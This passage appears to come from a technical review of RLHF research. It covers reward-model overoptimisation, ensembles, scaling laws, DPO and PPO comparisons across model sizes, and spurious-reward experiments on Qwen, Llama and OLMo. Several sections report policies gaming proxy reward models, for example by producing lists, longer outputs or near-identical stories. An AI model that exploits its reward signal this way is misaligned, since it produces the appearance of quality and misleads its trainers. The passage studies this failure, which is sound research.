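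The general pattern matched that of the original study. In best-of-n selection, changing the size of the proxy or the amount of its training data had a similar effect on the gold score. PPO overoptimised more the longer it ran. Coste and colleagues compared the curves by eye and reported no values of $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so the match is only qualitative.

Coste and colleagues also complicated the best-of-n comparison by flipping 25% of the labels at random. In the main text they justify this as realistic, since human raters often disagree about as much. In an appendix they add that they found overoptimisation hard to see without the noise. Compute limited n to 12,500, which took about 700 A100 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts.

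The difficulty comes from where the fitted curve peaks. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.15, that would be at n of about 180,000, far beyond their limit. Label noise makes the proxy worse and moves the peak to a smaller n. But the noisy Pythia proxies differ from OpenAI's in their labels as well as their base model, so an earlier peak would not show that open models overoptimise more easily.

Random flips also differ from human disagreement. Coste and colleagues flipped the labels on obvious choices as often as on close ones, while people mostly disagree about close ones. A proxy reward model trained on human labels may therefore make different mistakes from one trained on randomly flipped labels.

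Even with clean labels, some of the 44-million-parameter proxies overoptimised in best-of-n selection. Of five that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are equally robust. The Pythia result suggests that an individual proxy's loss is a poor guide to whether it will overoptimise.

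### What ensembles of reward models achieved

If proxies with different seeds make different mistakes, combining them should make those mistakes harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data and tried combining their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

Suppose the five proxies score a bad response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all give a good response 1.3. The bad response has the higher mean, 1.4, because one proxy badly overrates it. The good response scores higher under both of the more cautious rules, since the bad response gets 0.9 if we take the lowest score and about 1.08 if we subtract half the variance from the mean.

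In best-of-n selection with the 44-million-parameter proxies, both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation with and without label noise, but the mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages overstate the difference between the responses, since in direct comparisons with noisy labels, the ensembles' choices beat a single proxy's only about 58% of the time.

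With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point without overoptimisation.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. At Google, they pretrained T5 models with five different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and then made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles built from the same pretrained model with ensembles built from different ones. They used a larger T5 reward model to compare Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n selection with the SFT policy's summaries. The chosen summaries won 85.3%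 of the time when selected with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from the same pretrained model, and 90.0% with an ensemble built from different ones.

Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. After an assistant was trained against one of them, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

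The Pythia result looked better partly because the proxies learnt from the gold model's labels and the same gold model then scored the outcome. If the gold model gives lists higher scores and all the proxies learn to do the same, the experiment counts more lists as better quality. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such biases by hand. They also used a second judge, PaLM 2, which had not learnt from the same preferences and detected more overoptimisation than the T5 judge. The members of each Pythia ensemble also shared the same pretraining, which was the less effective arrangement in the T5 experiments.

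Most small projects cannot train several language models from scratch, though Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 T5 models. Running an ensemble takes fewer resources. Five frozen 1.3-billion-parameter reward models need about 13 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) avoids most of that memory use by giving one shared network several scoring layers. Another option is to train a separate LoRA for each member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate scoring layers. Both methods make the members share even more of their parameters, so they do not address the mistakes that all members make.

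### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, but found no simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies did little better than guessing. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for this missing part. With $M$ for the number of comparisons, the highest gold score that a proxy can achieve is

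$$R_{\max}(M) = a + b\sqrt{\log M}.$$

The argument behind it treats optimisation as picking the best item from a random sample. If gold scores follow a bell curve, the best of $m$ random responses is on average about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. Comparing every pair among $m$ responses takes about $M = m^2/2$ comparisons, so 300,000 comparisons can rank about 775 responses. Since $\log m$ is then about half of $\log M$, the best response is about $\sqrt{\log M}$ standard deviations above the mean. No method can do much better, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest.

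The KL divergence sets a second limit, because a policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, however good its reward model. The smaller of the two limits applies, so a larger dataset helps little if the policy must stay very close to its starting point. According to the theory, the KL budget should grow in proportion to $\log M$.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series as the gold model. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, starting from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote the responses. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select the best of n responses, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192.

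In a second method, they reweighted the same 8,192 responses exponentially by their proxy scores. This approximates the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty without training a policy. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold score each formula explained ($R^2$) in four of the ten settings. Every formula had two free coefficients.

| Proxy and labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
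|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The $R^2$ of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract holds only for clean labels. With noisy labels, $R^2$ was between 94.7% and 96.3%. The noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so labels for close choices flipped more often than labels for obvious ones, and about a third of all labels changed.

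The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They hardly distinguish the proposed formula from plain $\log M$, because the two curves are nearly the same between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Half of the improvement over that range comes by about 10,300 comparisons under the proposed formula and by about 13,400 under $\log M$. Plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The preference for the square root of $\log M$ therefore rests mainly on the theory and on the larger proxies with clean labels, where the difference was statistically significant.

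Either way, extra comparisons soon add little, which helps small projects. But Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their training sets range from two prompts to 1,000. The curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons, and 10,000 comparisons over 5,000 prompts might do better than the same number over 33.

### How the 2022 formulas compare

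Aouad and colleagues did not test their formula against the two from 2022. The 2022 formulas describe how the gold score changes as optimisation against one proxy continues, while the new one describes how the peak gold score changes with the proxy's training data. They can both be true, because the peak in the best-of-n formula is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the new formula would only require that quantity to grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

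The theory also leaves out the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues set out to measure. Its proofs assume a proxy that gives each response the best possible estimate of its gold score from the available comparisons. Optimising harder against that proxy can stop helping, but on average it cannot lower the gold score. A real proxy can mislead the policy, so the theory explains what limits the height of the peak but not what happens beyond it.

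### Training policies against Qwen3 reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train Qwen3 policies to write stories. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained using votes on Reddit stories. The proxies were generative reward models, some of which reasoned before choosing between two stories. The paper measures gold quality as an Elo rating calculated from pairwise wins.

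The gold rating again rose and then fell in some runs. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning proxy of the same size, the rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies trained with reasoning proxies lost an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained with proxies that answered directly.

The timing of the peak looks different from that in the original study. With reasoning proxies, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, and smaller ones near the end, after about 460 steps. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results could be right, since a larger policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed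 and incomplete records of the KL divergence, and they don't use them as evidence for a precise curve.

A high gold score can also be a poor guide to how a reader would judge the stories. In one run with a proxy that answered directly, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

### Direction, shape and coefficients

| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
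|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model | 6B, GPT-3-style | 7B, AlpacaFarm | 70B, Llama |
| Proxies | 3M to 3B, GPT-3-style | 7M to 1.3B, Pythia | 0.6B to 4B, Qwen3 |
| Labels | Clean | Clean or 25% flipped | Clean or Bradley-Terry noise |
| Largest n | 60,000 | 12,500 | 8,192 |
| Policy training | PPO | PPO | None |
| Formula fitted | Gold score against KL | None | Peak gold score against number of comparisons |

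Overoptimisation follows the same general pattern in open models as in proprietary ones. Optimising too hard against a proxy reward model can lower the gold score, and training the proxy on more data helps. Different teams have found this with different model families, gold models and training algorithms, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to GPT-3.

The evidence for the shape of the curve is weaker. Pythia and Qwen3 policies improved, peaked and then got worse, but many formulas can produce such a curve, and none of the open experiments here tested whether the 2022 formulas fit better than others. The original threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not carry over to Qwen3. The smallest Qwen3 training sets fell below it, yet a smooth curve fitted the results closely, which leaves little room for a flat stretch at the start. Qwen3 proxies may need fewer examples than OpenAI's did, or the threshold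 may have been specific to the original set-up, as Gao and colleagues suspected when other tests inside OpenAI disagreed with part of the pattern.

There is no evidence that the coefficients carry over to open models, and they probably do not, because they depend on the gold model, the starting policy, the label noise and how researchers estimate KL. For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio, which is close to the KL divergence only while the two policies are similar. Since a small change in $\beta$ can move PPO's peak by hundreds of nats, the 2022 paper is not a reliable source for an open model's stopping point.

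Checking the best-of-n formula would take little compute and no new training. Aouad and colleagues already have gold and proxy scores for about a million responses, which can be used to estimate the gold score at every n up to 8,192. Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the scores for n up to 1,000 and predicting the rest would repeat OpenAI's original test on open models.

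## Which findings change with the size or family of the model?

Few researchers fit scaling curves. More often, researchers want to know which of two training methods works better, or which learning rate to use, and they hope the answer will hold for larger models and other families. But several recent studies report answers that reverse between two sizes of the same family, and one well-known result appeared in Qwen models but hardly at all in Llama or OLMo. Some of these differences come from the scoring, the settings or the test data rather than the models themselves.

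### A ranking that reversed at 7 billion parameters

Li compared eight training algorithms on Qwen 2.5 instruct models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Five were offline methods: SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. The other three were versions of GRPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

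where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. The loss compares average log-probabilities per token, so a response isn't at a disadvantage just for being long.

SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% of the problems correct, but the best at 7 billion, with 85.8%. SFT went from best at 1.5 billion (54.4%) to worst at 7 billion (76.4%). Li concludes that rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer do not predict rankings at 7 billion.

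These figures count an answer as correct only if the model writes it in the prescribed format. Li also reports a flexible count, which accepts the right number in other formats. The table gives the strict count first, then the flexible one. The 1.5B and 3B values come from single runs made before Li corrected the seed error, so SimPO's 1.5B score is higher here than its corrected average.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
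|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 / – | 10.7 / 62.9 | 75.8 / – |
| SFT | 54.7 / 55.6 | 18.0 / 44.3 | 76.4 / 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 / 49.8 | 16.5 / 42.9 | 83.9 / 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 / 52.3 | – | 81.4 / 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 / 51.2 | – | 80.2 / 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 / 43.1 | 6.9 / 40.6 | 85.8 / 81.0 |

With the flexible count, SimPO ranks fourth of five at 7 billion parameters instead of first. Its lead came from putting answers in the right format rather than from better maths. SFT falls from first to last in both counts, so that part of the reversal does not depend on formatting.

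At 3 billion parameters, SFT raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the flexible score by 19, so whether training appears to help depends on which score is used. The untrained model could solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answer in the required format. Formatting therefore also explains most of the increase in the untrained model's strict score, from 10.7% at 3 billion parameters to 75.8% at 7 billion.

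In the main comparison, Li trained all the parameters of models up to 3 billion parameters but used LoRA at 7 billion, so the training method changed along with the size. LoRA had only a small effect at 3 billion, but its effect could be different at 7 billion. A LoRA run took 12 or 13 minutes at 3 billion parameters and at least five and a half hours at 7 billion. The extra parameters can't explain a difference that large, so the two set-ups may have differed in some other way.

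Each 7B score also amounts to a single run, because Li corrected the seed error only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and the repeated 7B runs gave identical scores. With 1,319 test problems, a score near 85% has a standard error of about one point, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could be chance even before allowing for variation between runs.

SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters may be partly due to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. With these values, the preferred response meets the margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 nats higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. The loss keeps pushing the two responses apart long after DPO's push would have weakened, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit the drift. A smaller γ or a larger β might have produced a different ranking.

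The methods also differed much less on problems unlike the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and the best GRPO version all scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That range is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods is not meaningful, including SimPO's rise to second place, which Li points out.

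### What the online runs were rewarded for

An online version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, the best of all eight methods at that size and 8.9 points above DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters it scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. Li did not run it at 3 or 7 billion, so the study cannot show how the advantage of online training changes at those sizes.

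Li does not state what reward these runs used or describe a reward model. Li attributes the improvement from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to the larger model generating enough correct solutions to learn from, which suggests that a program checked the final answers. The preference pairs for DPO and related methods came from the models' own attempts at the training problems, not from people. The study is therefore better evidence about training on maths than about RLHF with a learned reward model.

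### Twenty variants and no winner

Li's finding that no DPO variant significantly beat DPO came from a strict test. One of the 20 variants is DPO itself, which leaves 19 comparisons. With that many, at least one would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 and requiring a p-value below 0.0026.

The stricter threshold guards against false discoveries, but with five runs per method it also misses real gains. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but this difference was not significant under that threshold (p = 0.013). Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain. That is far too optimistic, because the standard error of the difference between ORPO and DPO is about 1 point.

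Li found no significant improvement over DPO, and would very probably have detected one of 10 points in this set-up. SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO, a clearly significant difference. The lack of a significant improvement doesn't show that all the variants are equally good, and their averages ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%. Li estimates that changing the loss function has an effect of about 1 point, which fits only the variants closest to DPO.

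### DPO settings that do not carry over

Li used the same learning rate at every size and did not tune each method separately. Mahadik and colleagues studied only DPO, but varied its learning rate and β on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

On Elo ratings, one of the measures of chat quality, the best and worst of 16 settings at 4 billion parameters were about 295 points apart, so the best policy would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%. If that gain belongs to the best setting, the worst one ended about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it about two times out of three. A researcher who chose that setting could conclude that DPO makes the model worse.

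The best settings also changed with model size. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine combinations of settings on every model and ranked them by average score on four chat tests. The rankings for the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.70, and those for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion had correlations with one another of 0.48 to 0.82. But every correlation between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger ones was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72.

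Some of these correlations are weak evidence on their own, because each setting had only one training run and, with only nine settings, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. All six comparisons between the groups were negative, which is stronger evidence, although they reuse the same five rankings and so are not independent.

The 0.6B ranking is the least reliable because it is the only one on which the two judges disagreed. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's responses may have been too similar for the judges to tell apart. But the reversal also appears at 1.7B, where the ranking was again the opposite of the larger models' and the judges largely agreed.

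The best learning rate also depended on the goal. At 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.0000004 gave the best chat results, but a rate five times as high, 0.000002, was best for a group of fixed tests of maths, science, common sense and instruction following. At every size, the best β over all the tests was 0.01, the lowest value tried, so a lower one might have worked better.

### Changing the preference data

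Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback in place of their main dataset, which came from the Olmo 3 project. They started from the same SFT models and used the same tests. They scored a reused setting by its regret, which is 0 if the setting is the best of the nine on the new dataset and 1 if it is the worst.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
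| Regret when reusing the old dataset's best setting | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the two largest sizes, the best setting for one dataset was the worst for the other. At 0.6B, the same setting was best on both datasets, so an experiment on that model would not have revealed this. Regret does not measure how much the nine settings differed in quality, so a regret of 1 could still be a small loss.

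The datasets also differed in size. Mahadik and colleagues describe 600 updates as roughly 30% of a run on the main dataset and 144 as roughly 30% of a run on UltraFeedback, so the UltraFeedback runs had about a quarter as many updates. A policy trained for fewer updates may need a higher learning rate to change as much, and the best UltraFeedback setting used the highest learning rate tested. The length of training could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of the data.

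The DPO loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor guide for choosing a setting, although it would have taken little compute to use. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat tests, and at 0.6 billion parameters that setting was the worst one. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that better accuracy on preference pairs did not go with a higher win rate.

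Short runs on the target model were better for choosing settings than full runs on a smaller one. After 600 updates, the rankings of settings over all the tests already correlated with the final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90, lowest at 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion, the best setting after 600 updates was also the best at the end, whereas the setting tuned on the 1.7B model was the worst choice. With a limited budget, it makes sense to start several runs at the target size and stop the weaker ones early.

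### PPO below 500 million parameters

With the smallest models, training can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the method under test. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) took five models with 70 to 410 million parameters through SFT, reward-model training and PPO on each of three kinds of text: simple children's stories (TinyStories), news (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103). All 15 combinations used the same settings apart from the rank of the LoRA adapters.

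Haque and colleagues describe three ways in which PPO failed. In one, some versions of the usual software silently marked the LoRA parameters as untrainable when PPO began. The policy kept generating text and the code kept computing losses, but the policy did not change. They fixed this by merging the SFT adapter into the model and attaching a new one. Because the fault is in the software, it could also affect larger models, and a researcher who missed it could easily conclude that PPO has no effect on small models.

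The second failure involved bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. PPO computes a probability ratio by exponentiating the difference between two log-probabilities. For log-probabilities near −5, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart, so rounding can change the ratio by around 3%. Haque and colleagues saw ratios above a million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters and switched to 32-bit numbers. But a ratio of a million requires the log-probabilities to differ by almost 14, far more than rounding the final values could produce. Something else must have contributed, such as errors earlier in the calculation or an update that had already damaged the policy.

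In the third failure, extreme rewards caused the policy to produce incoherent text. To address this, the code rescaled the rewards and clipped them at three standard deviations, skipped any minibatch with an average ratio above 5, and restored the last saved parameters if any value became infinite or undefined.

Haque and colleagues tested the fixes with an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. With the ordinary adapter, the reward did not change. When they unfroze the adapter but had no reference policy, training crashed in the first small batch. Only the complete system finished all 250 steps. This shows that the complete system can prevent a crash, but not which of its parts were necessary. They also ran the test only on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with children's stories, a combination that gained nothing from PPO even with all the fixes.

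### Three gains in fifteen runs

For each kind of text, the table gives the SFT model's perplexity, followed by the change in average reward between SFT and PPO. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An asterisk marks a significant change. Each combination had its own reward model, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between cells.

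| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 51.4; −0.08 | 70.3; −0.19 | 115.1; −0.06 |
| Pythia 160M | 13.5; +0.24 | 29.4; −0.20 | 53.5; +0.04 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.5; +1.36* | 16.2; −0.26 | 25.4; −1.04* |
| SmolLM2 135M | 7.0; +0.23 | 18.8; −0.19 | 24.4; +0.02 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 5.3; +0.72* | 12.7; 0.00 | 16.7; +0.27* |

In their abstract, Haque and colleagues emphasise that training was stable in every run and that PPO helped where the SFT model was fluent and the reward informative. Three of the 15 combinations improved significantly, one got significantly worse and 11 showed no clear change. With a correction for 15 tests, like the one Li used, the smallest of the three gains would no longer be significant. Each combination also had only one PPO run, so the tests measure variation between prompts but not between seeds.

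From these results, Haque and colleagues propose that PPO works when the SFT model's perplexity is below 20 and the reward model can tell good responses from bad ones. All five reward gains above 0.2 occurred where perplexity was below 20. But three of the eight combinations of model and text below that threshold did not improve, and all three involved news articles. The reward fell or stayed level for every model on news and rose for four of the five on children's stories, so the kind of text explains the pattern about as well as perplexity does. Perplexity is also hard to compare across texts and model families, because some texts are easier to predict and different tokenisers divide the same text differently.

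Haque and colleagues made the rejected responses without human involvement, by cutting text off mid-sentence, shuffling sentences, or pairing a prompt with the wrong continuation. The reward model trained on these pairs, rather than people, then scored the finished policies. The highest reported win rate, 59.9%, is an estimate from that model's scores, not from comparisons by a judge. A higher score may only mean that the policy had learnt to avoid these artificial faults.

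The paper also claims that its policies outperform public instruction-tuned models with far less training data. Its PPO policies scored higher than the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models of the same size in three of six comparisons, according to a reward model trained for that kind of text. The data comparison is also misleading because it sets 10,000 fine-tuning examples against trillions of tokens for the public models. Nearly all of those tokens were used in the original training of SmolLM2, which the paper's policies also build on.

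On Wikipedia text, PPO made the 410-million-parameter Pythia model much worse and the slightly smaller SmolLM2 model a little better, which is the table's one hint about the effect of model family. SmolLM2 was trained on more and newer data, and its 135-million-parameter version had about the same perplexity on that text as the Pythia model three times its size. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor way to decide whether a model is too small for PPO.

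### How much poor tuning can explain

One response to reversals like these is that small models are fine for research but researchers tune them too little. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make that case in *Small-Scale Experiments* with experiments on pretraining, the initial training on text. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters, trying many combinations of settings at each size, and checked whether the results for the smaller models predicted the loss of the larger ones.

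With 4 combinations of settings per model size, the researchers saw no relation between size and loss. The relation was still unreliable with 16 combinations. With 64 it was clear but predicted the loss of larger models poorly, and the predictions were accurate only with 256. The researchers explain this by saying that good settings are rarer for small models. Among random combinations, 7.9% came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

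At these percentages, nine random combinations have a 52% chance of including a good one at 4 million parameters and a 95% chance at 134 million. If a researcher compares two methods at the smaller size, trying nine combinations for each, there is about an even chance that only one method gets a good combination, in which case the result reflects luck more than the methods.

A thorough search is still feasible because small runs use so little compute. When the amount of data grows in proportion to the model, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or about 65,000 with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used this approach to decide where to put the normalisation layers in a language model, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their results from models with at most 134 million parameters favoured the placement that is now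 standard. They still had to use judgement, because one way of extrapolating the fitted curves to much larger models favoured the other placement.

This argument applies well to Li's study, which used a single learning rate and did not tune each method separately. Such a comparison could be unreliable at small sizes, and we can't tell from it whether SimPO or its settings failed at 1.5 billion parameters. The argument conflicts less with Mahadik and colleagues' results than it might seem to. They showed that a particular learning rate and β do not carry over between sizes. Lourie and colleagues tune each size separately and then compare the best results, which can work even if the best settings change with size.

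There are two reasons to doubt that the same remedy would work for preference training. Lourie and colleagues can rank hundreds of runs without much computation because, when the training data is fixed, lower pretraining loss goes with better abilities. They limit their advice to such experiments. In DPO, held-out loss was a poor guide to quality, and every setting has to be tested with a judge, which takes much more computation.

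It is also uncertain whether larger models are easier to tune in preference training. Mahadik and colleagues simulated several search strategies on their stored results. Strategies that learn from earlier trials beat random search by the most at 8 and 14 billion parameters and by almost nothing at 1.7 billion. Random search should have done well on the larger models if good settings were common there, so larger models may not be easier to tune, contrary to the pretraining result. This evidence is weak because the simulations interpolated results for untested settings and the search ranges differed between sizes.

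### Random rewards that improved Qwen

The most striking difference between model families comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model with answer checks, as in Song and colleagues' experiments. Unlike RLHF, it uses no human preferences or learned reward model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with GRPO, then replaced the correct rewards with useless ones.

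Correct rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The first version of the paper reported gains of 28.8 points from correct rewards, 24.6 from rewarding only wrong answers, and 16.4 from rewarding any answer inside the expected box. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same kinds of reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, points out that the Qwen model's gains from random rewards mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

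Part of the gain may have come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list the study among several whose starting scores were lower than the same models get with a standard prompt. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, subtracts about 15 points to correct for this. By this rough estimate, the gain is about 5 points for random rewards, 10 for wrong answers and 15 for correct ones, which restores a clear advantage for correct rewards.

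*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers as the original experiment, reports that a meaningless prompt raises the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt, without any training. Training with random rewards raised the score only slightly more. Training may have brought out an ability that the default prompt had failed to elicit, and many different prompts or rewards could do that.

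### Why only some models respond

In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trace the gains from training on random rewards to a bias in GRPO that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Without a bias, random rewards should cancel out, because each response is as likely to become more probable as less probable. The suspected source of the bias is clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO.

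Suppose the limits on the probability ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a probability of 90% would reach the upper limit at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise, but it stops the token from falling further once it drops below 72%. A token with a probability of 2% can reach both limits, at 1.6% and 2.4%. Over many random updates, common tokens should therefore gain a little. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code without running it, and this habit is correlated with correct answers. After training with spurious rewards, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to more than 90%, but a model without such a habit has nothing useful for this training to strengthen.

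*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It argues that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers and random rewards therefore reinforce fewer mistakes. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found a Llama model that benefited from spurious rewards, but only on two kinds of reasoning task. That model almost never wrote code before or after training, so a habit of writing code cannot be the whole explanation.

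Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers trained and tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

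*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with a newer model. Qwen3-8B improved substantially after training on incorrect rewards, while the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B stayed low on the same tests. The paper takes this as a sign that Qwen3 had also seen test problems, though its completion test found weaker evidence of memorised problems in Qwen3 than in the older model. Researchers cannot check this directly because Qwen's training data is not public.

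### One family before and after a change of data

Fully open models allow a cleaner test because outsiders can compare checkpoints from different stages of the original training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B, one of the models that had seemed immune. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from shortly afterwards, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses a selected mixture with more task-focused text.

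Mao and colleagues generated responses to artificial maths problems and assigned rewards at random. They trained the early and later checkpoints on the same responses and rewards, 16 times for each combination. The early checkpoint started at 2.5% accuracy and the later one at 13.5%.

| Source of the responses | Model trained | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Early | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
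| Early checkpoint | Later | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Early | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Because the problems were artificial, memorised answers could not explain all of the gain. Both models had the same number of mistakes rewarded by chance, so something about the model itself, not the quality of its responses, made the later checkpoint gain more. The two checkpoints belong to the same family and have the same number of parameters, yet random rewards affected them almost as differently as they affected Qwen and Llama.

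The best runs make the effect look much larger than it usually is. In the second row of the table, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Someone who trains with random rewards and keeps the best of 16 runs is still using the correct answers to choose that run. The last row is stronger evidence because its average gain would be nearly 12 points even without the best run.

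In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, using a checkpoint from later in mid-training that had an accuracy of 20.5%. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction seems to trigger a way of working that random updates can then strengthen, even when there is no problem to solve.

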